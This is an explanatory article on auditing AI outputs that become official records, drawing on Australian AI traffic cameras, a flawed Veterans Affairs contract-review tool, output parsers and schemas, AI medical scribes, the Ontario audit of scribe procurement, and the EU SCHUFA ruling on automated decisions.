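# Checking AI outputs that are turned into recorded actions or decisions

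## How an AI output becomes a recorded action or decision

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in work that ends in an official entry, such as a fine, a payment, an exam score or a line in a patient's file. Often nobody looks closely at the individual case before the entry is made. Checking such a system in use means finding out whether its entries are right and whether anyone could prove it later. This work draws on auditing, statistics and record-keeping. It differs from the testing developers do before release because it examines the entries that affect people rather than the model.

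Traffic enforcement in Australia is a useful example because public auditors there have published figures on it. In Victoria, cameras on mobile trailers photograph every passing vehicle, and image-recognition software searches the pictures for drivers using a phone and people not wearing a seatbelt properly. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office examined the program in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). The Department of Justice and Community Safety is responsible for the program, the contractor Jenoptik Australia operates the cameras and the AI, and Victoria Police decides whether to fine anyone.

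### The chain from input to recorded result

The chain starts with an *input*, here a photograph. The AI model uses it to produce a *raw output*, which is a label, a score, a piece of text or a command to another program, before any other software or person changes it. A *conversion step* then turns the raw output into something with consequences. This step may be a software rule, such as one that sends every image scoring above a threshold to a reviewer and deletes the rest, or a human act, such as a signature or a police officer's decision. One chain can contain several conversion steps.

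The police then send the driver an infringement notice, which is the *action*. The *recorded result* is the entry that others rely on afterwards, here the fine and demerit points. It is kept in a *system of record*, the database or register whose entry counts as the official one.

In the last step, people use the record later, often without ever having seen the input. In Queensland, for example, demerit points go onto a driver's traffic history, and a driver who gets too many can lose their licence, according to the Queensland Government's *Double demerit points*. A wrong number of points can therefore cause harm long after the offence, in a decision about something else.

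The same chain takes other forms outside traffic enforcement. In a clinic, software drafts a note of the consultation, the doctor signs it, and it goes into the patient's file. Queensland Health was trialling such a system when the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) was published. In an exam, a model marks an essay and the software records the score automatically. An AI agent (a model that can operate other programs) can directly change a customer's entry in a database.

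### Three questions about a record

Someone who asks whether such a system "works" may be asking whether the output was right, whether the record matches the output, or whether anyone can show either of these afterwards. The answers can differ for the same fine.

The output is right if it matches what happened in the car. The Victorian audit reproduces a picture of a wallet, which Jenoptik supplied as an example of an object that a viewer could mistake for a mobile device. If the software labels the wallet a phone, the output is wrong, even if every later step passes it on accurately.

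A record can depart from a correct output in several ways. The Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023) acknowledged that the state's camera system wrongly gave drivers double demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences between November 2021 and August 2023. The offences were correctly recorded and the fines were correct, according to InQld's *What a sorry bunch* (2023), so better image recognition would not have prevented the error. Barton's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* reported that the error affected 1,842 drivers, 626 of whom wrongly lost their licences.

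A correct record may still not hold up as evidence in court. In 2026, South Australian police withdrew 8,383 speeding fines, worth about 4.7 million Australian dollars, that were based on ordinary speed cameras without AI. Tiền Phong's *Hủy 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì lỗi sử dụng camera tốc độ* reported that the police maintained the cameras had been accurate, but that operators had run the routine tests during camera sessions instead of beforehand. The timing satisfied the state's regulations but, according to Head Topics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million*, did not strictly satisfy the Australian Standard behind the certificate that a court accepts as evidence. If the police are right, the measurements and records were correct, but the police could not defend them in court. Drivers had already paid another 70,184 fines from the same period, and the police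 did not refund them.

### Most of the decisions are silent

The Victorian cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles from July 2023 to September 2025. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office gives the share that reached each stage. Two totals in the table are approximate because they are calculated from its rounded rates.

| Stage | Per 1,000 vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras photographed the vehicle | 1,000 | 31,437,979 |
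| AI passed an image to human review | 147 | about 4.6 million |
| Reviewers passed a potential offence to police | 7 | about 220,000 |
| Police issued an infringement | 6 | 188,493 |

Most of what the AI does happens between the first row and the second, though public argument about such cameras tends to concern the bottom row. The software found nothing for about 853 vehicles in every 1,000, or nearly 27 million in all, so the process ended and no reviewer saw the image. These are *passed-over cases*, and the other 147 in every 1,000 are *flagged cases*. A passed-over case is also a decision, even though no letter goes out and no register changes.

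The system also deletes rejected images automatically. State regulations require deletion within 24 hours, unless the department or Jenoptik needs an image for monitoring, in which case they may keep it for up to six months. The rule has a good reason, since nearly all of these images presumably show people who did nothing wrong, but once an image is deleted, nobody can establish whether the software was right about that vehicle. The department has a procedure for retrieving some images from the cameras to check the AI's accuracy, so some rejections can still be reviewed. However, the audit report doesn't give a figure for the offences that the AI missed.

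The bottom row also needs care, because a missing fine does not always mean that somebody judged the driver innocent. Victoria Police held back many camera notices during industrial action between September 2024 and January 2025, and never issued 266,958 of them, according to the Office of the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The commissioner does not break that number down by camera type. Some of the drop from 7 to 6 in the table may therefore have nothing to do with the pictures.

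### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a finding of an offence where there was none, and a *false negative* is a finding of no offence where there was one. Neither term means much unless we know which link in the chain made the finding.

If the AI flags the wallet as a phone, that is a false positive of the AI. If a reviewer then rejects the image, the driver never hears of it, and the chain as a whole has made no mistake. A false positive of the whole chain is a fine sent to a driver who committed no offence. In Victoria, about 141 of every 147 flagged cases (96 per cent) end without a fine. Many of these are probably the AI's false positives, but others are images that showed too little to prove anything or came from a camera session that a team leader found invalid, so 96 per cent is not the AI's error rate.

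False negatives can also arise at more than one step. The AI may miss a driver who is holding a phone. A reviewer may also reject an image of a real offence, since Jenoptik's staff can reject an image when they are not sure what it shows. That practice protects drivers from wrongful fines, but some real offences will be missed as a result.

Whoever sets the rule for flagging has to trade one kind of error against the other. A looser rule misses fewer offences but sends more innocent drivers' pictures to reviewers. Queensland's program flags a far smaller share than Victoria's. The Queensland Audit Office reports that in 2024 the state's AI made 208.4 million assessments and flagged 2.7 million, about 13 in every 1,000. Comparing that with Victoria's 147 is not a fair test of the software, because Queensland may assess the same photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. Even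 a fair comparison of flagging rates would not show which state misses more offences, because that requires someone to check pictures the AI did not flag.

The question matters because there are so many of these pictures. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 in every 1,000 vehicles the Victorian AI passed over had contained an offence. It would have missed about 188,000 offences, as many as the police fined. A driver who is wrongly fined has every reason to contest the fine, but a driver whose offence is missed won't complain, and anyone harmed by the miss won't know about it. Complaints and court cases therefore provide almost no evidence of this kind of error.

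### Why a good test score does not answer the questions

Before an organisation starts using an AI system, someone usually tests it on examples with known answers and reports a score. The score is useful, but it doesn't settle any of the three questions for a given record.

An accuracy score is an average over many cases, so it does not show whether the output behind one particular fine was right. When offences are rare, the score can also mislead about the flagged cases as a group. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 vehicles contain an offence, close to the 0.47 per cent that a Victorian government website reported for July to September 2025, and that the software gives the correct answer for 99 per cent of offenders and 99 per cent of everyone else. Among a million vehicles, it correctly flags 4,950 of the 5,000 with an offence and wrongly flags 9,950 of the 995,000 without one. About two thirds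 of its flags are therefore false positives, even though it is 99 per cent accurate. Software that never flagged anybody would score higher, at 99.5 per cent, because it would be right about every vehicle without an offence.

An image recognition score also does not cover what gets recorded, because the test measures only the raw output. In Queensland, the problem was in the demerit points, so such a test would not have caught it.

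A test score applies to one version of the software, so using it as evidence for a particular fine requires knowing which version examined the photograph. In March 2024 the Victorian department approved a change to the AI after an outside company had tested it, and Jenoptik tried the change on two cameras. The department has no records of what happened after May 2024. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the department could not be certain which version the cameras had been running from March 2024. The uncertainty lasted until December 2025, when Jenoptik put a newly approved version on all of them. The auditors noted that the outside testing was good practice, but for most of that period nobody could be sure which fines the test results applied to.

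### Approving each case and reviewing a sample

People can have two different roles in this process. In the first, a person must approve a case before the action takes effect. In Victoria, Jenoptik's staff check flagged images in several stages, and the police make the final decision on every fine. In Queensland, two people at the state's revenue office review each potential offence that reaches them.

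In the other role, a person examines some of the cases after the system has processed them, to learn how often it goes wrong. Queensland's transport department runs weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments, and the Victorian department retrieves images from the cameras for a similar purpose.

Approval can stop a wrongful fine before it reaches the driver, which later review cannot do. But it covers only the cases sent to a reviewer. Even if every reviewer in Victoria were infallible and every fine were correct, the number of missed offences would be as unknown as it is now. A sample can include cases the AI did not flag, provided that the images are kept long enough, and if the sample is random, its findings extend to the cases nobody examined. It does little for those cases individually, since a driver wrongly fined outside the sample still has the fine.

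Having people approve AI outputs also does not show how often they approve mistakes. Western Australia sent out nearly 54,000 seatbelt notices from AI cameras between October 2025 and April 2026, and officials there say that staff check the images before each notice goes out. About 3,400 recipients asked for a review, and the state withdrew more than 2,000 notices, Lam Giang reported in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*, drawing on Perth newspapers. An official said the withdrawals were under 4 per cent of all notices and took this to mean that most people accepted they had done wrong. The inference is weak. Some withdrawals may be acts of leniency, so the figure could overstate the errors. It could also understate them, because contesting a notice takes time and effort, and some people will pay a fine they do not deserve. Only the notices that recipients contested got a second look,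 and they are a poor guide to the remaining 50,000.

The same caution applies to the Victorian auditors' finding that the process for verifying images and issuing infringements was working as intended. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office lists its methods as reading the program's documents, watching staff verify images at Jenoptik's premises, interviewing the people involved and attending demonstrations. It does not list re-examining a sample of images. The finding is good evidence that the safeguards exist and that staff follow them, but it includes no estimate of how many of the 188,493 infringements were wrong.

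## Tracing the path and finding where the record can depart from the output

An organisation can only check the steps it knows about, so the work begins with a list of every step between the input and the recorded result. A good way to make the list is to trace one finished case backwards. Someone opens the entry in the system of record and asks, for each value, which program or person put it there and where that program or person got it. They repeat this until they reach the input. Design documents help, but they describe how the system was intended to work and can leave steps out.

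Each step on the list needs an owner, the person who can change the step and has to answer for it. The list should also state what error the step could add even if all its inputs were correct, so that people don't blame the AI model for a mistake that a later program made. Each possible error then needs to be matched with an existing check that would show it. A check counts only if its result would change when the fault is present. For example, two officers who examine a photograph can tell whether the driver held a phone, but they would reach the same answer whether the register later added the right number of demerit points or twice as many. If no check passes this test, the step is a *verification gap*, a point where an error can arise and no existing check can show it.

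Steps that prepare the input for the model belong on the list too, although they come before the raw output.

### One path on paper

The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), by the consultancy IIS Partners, maps the state's phone and seatbelt camera program. At the time, a fine took the following path.

| Step | Who ran it |
|---|---|
| The AI flags some of the camera's images, and the system deletes the rest | Camera and AI supplier |
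| An employee checks each flag and releases or deletes the images | Camera and AI supplier |
| A daily batch job copies the images to a government database, and the data about them goes into a separate one | Transport department |
| Officers judge the images in an online portal, which uses the number plate to fill in details from the state's vehicle register | Revenue office, with the transport department's portal and register |
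| The portal creates the infringement record and the notice | Revenue office, with the same portal |
| A contractor prints and posts the notice | Mailing house |
| The recipient pays, makes an enquiry or names another driver | Revenue office |

The consultants' table of information flows omits demerit points, although their document elsewhere names the transport department as responsible for them. The omission is understandable because the consultants were looking for privacy risks, but the points are where Queensland's records went wrong between 2021 and 2023. The Queensland Government's web page for drivers, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, omits a different step. It describes flagged images as going to the revenue office and does not mention the supplier's employees, who in 2024 stopped about 95 per cent of flagged cases from going further. A list built from either document alone would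 miss an important step, so it helps to follow a real case.

### Input lost before the model reads it

Software often shortens or converts a document before the model reads it. If a claimant sends a 30-page medical file and the software passes on only the first ten pages, the model may correctly report that those pages contain no diagnosis. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary cannot tell that pages are missing.

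A tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had this fault, among others. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote it in March 2025 to find contracts that Veterans Affairs could cancel. It flagged more than 2,000. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of it that June.

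The errors arose at several steps. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, so the model assessed many contracts from their opening pages alone. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. The model also had to extract each contract's value, and it gave a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model extracted an irrelevant number. The correct values were available in public databases, so the department could have skipped the extraction.

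Missing information caused another error. The tool marked every field "not found" for one contract but still flagged the contract, on the assumption that it covered administrative or similar services. According to ProPublica, the contract paid to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients.

The department defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each contract several times before anyone cancels it. Lavingia said that staff had later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. If so, many of these errors never reached a recorded result. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions, and the reporters identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled. That overlap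 doesn't prove that the flags caused the cancellations. Settling the matter would require a record of what the reviewers saw for each contract and what they changed. ProPublica reported that two US senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

### Getting an answer out of the text

A language model usually answers in sentences, so a program called a *parser* finds the number, date or code that the database needs and copies it into the right field. If a model writes, "The new allowance is $385 a week, which replaces the old rate of $412," a parser that takes the last number will record 412, even though the model's answer was correct.

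Researchers who test language models use parsers much like this one. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes code that takes the last number after a set phrase, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the code could turn "1.000" (one thousand) into 1.

The parser also needs a rule for when it cannot find an answer. *ABCD* (2026), a paper on bias in multiple-choice tests, chose an answer at random in such cases. That is defensible in a test, where a few random answers add a little noise to an average, but in a register it would create an entry about a real person with no evidence behind it. Default values do the same thing less visibly. If a benefits form stores 0 when the model does not mention any children, it records "not stated" as "none".

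How often parsers fail depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end every response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and used a fixed text pattern to extract it. On maths problems with free-form answers, the pattern failed on more than 60 per cent of responses from Meta's Llama-3 70B and about 20 per cent of those from Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, failure rates for medium and large models were often close to zero.

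After finding the answer, the software had to compare it with the correct one. On multiple-choice questions, it put Qwen-3 32B's accuracy almost 24 percentage points too low. Only half a point of that came from answers it failed to find, and nearly all the rest came from the comparison. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues treated another AI model's verdicts as correct. People who independently labelled a random sample agreed with 97.5 per cent of the model's verdicts on it.

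A carefully built parser does far better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a parser that tries several methods in turn succeeded on 98.7 per cent of 500 responses checked by hand. It also reports a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent. In an office that processed a million letters a year, a parser that took a wrong value from 0.9 per cent of them would record about 9,000 wrong values. Using a second AI model as the parser reduces the need for fixed patterns but does not eliminate errors. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), human annotators judged such a parser right about 96.4 per cent of the time on a task about ticket prices.

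These are laboratory figures, many of them from open models smaller than the best commercial ones, so an organisation cannot use them as its own error rate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats the model, prompt, format rules and parser as one system, because testing only the model or only the parser misses errors that arise between them. An organisation that replaces its model but keeps its parser should therefore test the combination again. The researchers stored the model's raw text and the parser's result for every case, and an organisation needs both to tell a model error from a parser error.

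### Forcing the answer into a form

Many developers try to avoid parsing problems by supplying a *schema*, which lists the permitted fields and the kind of value each one takes. The model provider's software then blocks text that would not fit the schema. The output is usually JSON, a common format that puts each value after the name of its field.

Output in a valid format can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84 per cent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 per cent of the values right. When providers enforced the schema for three of the models on 115 items drawn from audio, the share of correct values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

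*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces a large or complicated schema. The researchers suggest that a model writing freely can keep the rest of its answer correct by skipping a difficult field or leaving it empty. If a schema requires a date of birth and does not allow a blank, the model may supply a date that the documents do not contain. A schema for official records should therefore let the model mark a value as missing, and the next program should send the case to a person instead of filling the blank.

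With AI agents, the form is a command to another program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing the format made no difference to correctness for models that already produced well-formed commands. A well-formed command to refund the wrong customer will pass any format check.

### What a threshold does

A *threshold* turns a graded output, such as a score for how likely a picture is to show a phone, into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.80, two almost identical pictures may score 0.79 and 0.81, and only the second can lead to a fine.

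According to the Queensland Audit Office, Queensland's AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and flagged 2.7 million cases, of which the supplier's employees passed 137,000 to the revenue office. The state issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew. That is about 660 reviews at the revenue office and 550 fines per million assessments (not vehicles).

At this volume, a small change to the rule has large effects. If the software flagged one more assessment in every 1,000, the supplier's employees would receive about 208,000 extra cases a year, nearly 8 per cent more work. If it flagged one fewer, the same number of cases would end without anyone seeing them, and the system would delete the images. The fines that still went out would look the same in the register, so the list should include the current threshold, who can change it and when it was last changed.

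The auditors considered the large number of human reviews useful because people can check more of the AI's output while the supplier improves it. Those reviews can reveal a threshold that is too loose, since employees will reject more images, but not one that is too strict. The department's weekly audits could reveal a threshold that is too strict if they include images below it, but the auditors' report does not describe how the department selects images for these audits.

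### A correct finding and the wrong rule

After a person or program accepts a finding, software often uses a lookup table or a fixed rule to work out the consequence. For example, a table might list the demerit points for each offence code. If someone types the wrong number into a row, every driver with that code gets the wrong points, and checking the photographs won't reveal the error.

Queensland's double demerit error arose at this stage. State law doubles the points for a driver's repeat passenger seatbelt offence only if the passenger is under 16. Until November 2021, police enforced the seatbelt rules at the roadside, where an officer could establish the passenger's age. The cameras then began to detect the same offence, but the age was no longer available. The effect was the same as if the software had filled in the missing age with "under 16", though the Queensland Government's account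 does not describe the software in detail.

The error affected drivers with at least two seatbelt offences within 12 months, one of them a passenger offence detected by camera. When the government announced it in September 2023, 121 of the 1,842 people affected were serving a wrongful suspension and 505 had already served one. Another 868 were serving or had completed a period of good driving behaviour with extra conditions. The department found the error after 22 months, while analysing the offences the system had issued.

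Early descriptions identified the wrong step. The government called the error a design fault in the camera system, and Barton reported that it had left people "incorrectly fined". An incident report naming the failed step would have explained that the cameras detected real offences and the fines were right, but the rule for calculating points used an age that nobody had recorded. Investigators would then also know to check any other rule that the state wrote for roadside police and then applied to cameras.

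The state may now remove this step. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026) includes proposals to abolish demerit points for passenger-related seatbelt offences and to allow passenger nominations when cameras detect these offences. Abolishing the points would end the age problem, but allowing nominations would add a step at which a record could name the wrong person.

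### Wrong person, two entries, or a later change

A correct result can be recorded in the wrong person's file. Queensland's portal uses the number plate to find the registered owner, so a plate misread by one character could bring up a stranger's details. Revenue office staff can check the information against the register themselves, and a stranger who receives a photograph of an unfamiliar car will probably object. Hospital patients have less protection, because if software files a note under another patient with the same name, a doctor may rely on it before either patient sees it.

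Duplicates often occur when a program resends an instruction because it received no reply. If a payment instruction arrived and only the reply was lost, resending it makes the bank pay twice. Each payment looks correct on its own, so a reviewer who examines only one will approve it. A unique number for each payment prevents this, provided that the bank's system rejects any number it has already accepted. People can also cause duplicates. Queensland's staff can reissue an infringement notice through the portal, so anyone tracing that step should check what happens to the first notice.

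Some records are correct when the system saves them but become wrong later. A caseworker might correct a claimant's income in the afternoon, and an overnight program might then replace it with the AI's original figure from another database. A check made between the two changes would pass. The trace should therefore continue after the first entry and list every program and person able to change the record.

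Correcting a record is also a conversion step and can introduce new errors. Queensland's transport minister, Mark Bailey (2023), told parliament in *Camera Detected Offence Program* that the department was developing a procedure to update the affected drivers' records and would test it thoroughly. It planned to begin with people whose licences were still suspended.

### A benefit claim, step by step

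The table below traces an imagined claim for a housing allowance. The claimant uploads payslips and a tenancy agreement, an AI model reads them, and the office pays a weekly amount. The owner of each step appears in brackets.

Every step but one has a check. These checks are useful, but none would reveal the fault beside it. Two fail because they depend on the same information as the step they check. The officer's screen calculates the allowance from the same outdated table, and the confirmation letter goes to the address in the wrong person's file. Software can detect several of the other faults by comparing records, but only after someone has identified which records to compare.

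| Step and owner | Possible fault | Existing check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload program converts the documents to text (IT contractor) | It stops after 20 pages, and the latest payslip is on page 23 | Claimant sees a message that the upload succeeded | Nobody compares the pages sent with the pages the model read |
| Parser copies the monthly income from the model's answer (IT contractor) | It copies the yearly income | Form accepts only numbers | A wrong number is still a number |
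| Form fills in missing answers (digital services manager) | "Children: not stated" becomes 0 | None | The entry looks the same as a real answer of 0 |
| Threshold sends uncertain claims to an officer (benefits manager) | Someone sets it so that doubtful claims go straight to payment | Officers review the claims they receive | Nobody reviews the claims that skip them |
| Rate table gives the weekly allowance (policy team) | The program uses last year's table | Officer compares the amount with the one on screen | The screen uses the same table |
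| Program finds the claimant's file by name and date of birth (records manager) | It opens the file of another person with the same details | Office posts a confirmation letter | The letter goes to the other person's address |
| Payment program contacts the bank and tries again if it gets no reply (finance manager) | The bank pays twice | Finance staff compare monthly spending with the budget | One extra payment is too small to notice |
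| Overnight program updates the register (IT contractor) | It replaces an officer's correction with the old income | Officer checks the entry after saving it | Nobody looks again the next morning |

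## Settling what counts as a correct record

Tracing the path shows where errors can enter a record, but a checker also needs a way to tell whether a record is wrong. They compare the record with a judgement or piece of evidence called the *reference standard*. This might be the photograph for a camera fine, or a transcript of the consultation for a medical note.

The checker should settle the standard before looking at any cases. The error rate can depend heavily on the standard, so an organisation that chose one after seeing the results could report whichever rate it preferred. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They ran 142 simulated consultations through the scribes and had AI models check the notes against the transcripts. When the models were told to reject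 any finding they could reasonably dispute, 27.8 per cent of a sample of 115 notes contained an error. When one of the models reviewed the same possible errors and was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5 per cent.

### Choosing the reference standard

| Reference standard | What it can settle | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence, such as a photograph or transcript | Whether the record matches what the camera captured or people said | The evidence may leave out part of what happened |
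| Expert panel | Questions that need judgement, such as whether an eye scan shows disease | Experts disagree, and they can all make the same mistake |
| Rule or law | Whether the right consequence followed from the facts | The facts may be wrong |
| Later outcome | Whether a prediction came true | It arrives late, and the decision itself may change or hide it |

A record can meet one standard and fail another. In Queensland, the photographs confirmed the seatbelt offences, but the register was wrong under the law on demerit points. The checker therefore needs a suitable standard for each value in the record.

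Later outcomes work well as the standard for correctness when someone records them anyway. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients. Researchers could compare each prediction with whether the patient had died or had a complication. Outcomes are less useful for checking loan decisions, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

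When no outcome was recorded, experts can supply the answer. In another example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, researchers tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease against the majority verdict of at least seven eye specialists. This method works for a picture with one agreed answer, but a medical note has no single correct wording, so clinicians compare it with the evidence instead.

The evidence used to check a record may be incomplete. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) found that therapists' notes included information from watching and handling the patient, from measurements, and from the patient's chart. A checker who had only the transcript could mistake a true statement of this kind for an invention, and would not notice if the note left it out.

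### Faithful but wrong, or right by accident

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 50 milligrams of a blood pressure medicine a day. An AI scribe transcribes this as 15, and the clinic's software saves that number in her file. The record is wrong even though it matches the scribe's output exactly.

Now suppose the software copies the dose from her last prescription, which was 50, instead of the one in the note. Her file is correct, but only because her dose has not changed. If the next patient's dose has just changed, the software will record the old one.

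A checker who compares the file only with the scribe's output would pass the first record and fail the second. One who compares it only with what the patient said would fail the first and pass the second, missing both faults behind the second record. A checker needs both comparisons to tell whether the record is right and whether the system can be relied on to get the next one right.

Real scribes can also be right by accident. Fox and colleagues found several notes that described a patient as female although nobody had stated the patient's sex. That guess would be right for roughly half of patients, and checking the finished note would then reveal no error. The scribes in this study had no access to patient records, so the problem may be rarer in clinics whose software supplies these details.

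### Types of error and their consequences

Errors in a record fall into four types. The first three examples below come from notes that Fox and colleagues examined. Doctors reported the last one to Taylor, Jost and colleagues (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026).

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The record lacks something that belongs in it | The doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note does not mention them |
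| Invention | The record contains something with no basis in the evidence | A note of a telephone consultation includes findings from a physical examination |
| Distortion | The record changes something that is in the evidence | The patient recalled a blood sugar result of about 7.7 per cent, and the note has 7.0 |
| Misfiling | The record puts true information in the wrong place or under the wrong person | The note lists an anxiety medicine for the patient, but it was the patient's spouse who took it |

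Some errors fit more than one type, so the checker needs rules for borderline cases. If an allergy appears in the wrong section of a note, one checker may call it an omission and another a misfiling. The AI reviewers used by Fox and colleagues did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. A later check of 40 supposed omissions that the reviewers had rejected found that 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Other researchers require the fact to be in a particular section and would have counted some of these as errors.

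The checker should also grade each error by its likely consequences, since a count alone gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrongful licence suspension. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, had four doctors rate each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). They calculated two scores from the average rating, *w*. The first was *w* itself, and the second was *e^w − e*, where *e* is about 2.718, which rises much faster as errors become more serious. A fatal error counts as much as two and a half negligible ones (rated 2) on the first score and 31 on the second. No experiment can show which weighting is right, so an organisation should choose one in advance and publish the ungraded counts alongside the weighted score.

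Draper and colleagues tested seven scribes on eight simulated consultations. Omissions made up 83.8 per cent of the errors. The doctors rated only 5.3 per cent of omissions as serious (an average rating of 4 or more), compared with 18.8 per cent of inventions and 17.6 per cent of distortions. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60 per cent of the serious errors. A checker who looked only for inventions would have missed most of the serious errors.

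### The Ontario audit of AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reported on how the Canadian province chose AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, had approved 20 suppliers. During the selection, it gave every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The suppliers sent back the notes their scribes produced, and medical professionals from two health organisations assessed whether each note was accurate and complete. The auditors later reviewed the assessors' comments and reported the following counts.

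| Error | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing key details about mental health, in at least one of the two tests | 17 |

Six of the 17 had problems with mental health details in both tests. Every approved product made at least one type of error.

These figures count products, not notes or prescriptions, so the finding that 12 of 20 products recorded a wrong drug doesn't mean that scribes get 60 per cent of prescriptions wrong. The counts also don't show how serious each error was. The tests may have made the products look better than they are, because the suppliers created the notes out of the assessors' sight. Suppliers had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but the auditors pointed out that a supplier could have run a recording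 several times.

Accuracy scores had little influence on which products passed. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, and the approved products averaged 12 of those 20. It had no minimum score, so a supplier could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected a recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria already gave them enough.

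Critics objected that the tests were out of date and ignored the doctor's role. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that every serious use of them assumes a clinician will review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe, made similar points in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. In the same article, the geriatrician Nihal Haque described correcting a note in which his scribe had recorded that a patient abstained from alcohol, when the patient had two drinks a week.

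The first objection is a good reason not to quote the Ontario counts as current error rates, but scribes still make the same kinds of mistake. Among the notes that Fox and colleagues' three products wrote in June and August 2026, one replaced the patient's ibuprofen, a painkiller, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The tests used different consultations and standards, so comparing them can't show how much scribes have improved.

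The second objection is that the tests examined raw outputs, which doctors can correct before recording them. The number of errors that reach patients' files therefore depends on how many the doctors notice, which the Ontario tests did not measure. The auditors also found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario said it would work with suppliers to see whether future contracts could require this confirmation.

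### Error rates from real use

Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The doctors reported omissions in 18 per cent of the rated drafts and invented content in 11.5 per cent. In 9.3 per cent, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. The doctors considered 5.3 per cent of the drafts to contain an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

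The survey asked whether the draft left out anything the doctor would have included, so the reference standard was each doctor's own memory and judgement. This method is quick, and doctors know things that a transcript doesn't contain, but a doctor who had forgotten a detail could not report it missing. The results are useful evidence about drafts in a working clinic, but they may not hold for other doctors or for unrated notes, because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested.

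An AI's error rate also needs to be compared with doctors' error rate, because doctors make mistakes in their own notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with clinicians' notes from the same 18 appointments. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented information in 31 per cent of the company's AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes for the same visits.

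Finally, rates can differ simply because researchers count different things. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* reported that scribes omitted or misrecorded 26.3 per cent of key clinical elements in simulated visits. Fox and colleagues describe another study that found invented content in 1.47 per cent of sentences. At that rate, about 36 per cent of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one invention if errors occurred independently. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower. Researchers should always state what they counted.

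### Which step is the decision?

When a chain has several steps, the checker also has to know which one counts as the decision. Courts in Europe and Australia have approached this differently.

In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information and treated the details as a trade secret. European Union data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency would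 not have to give one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

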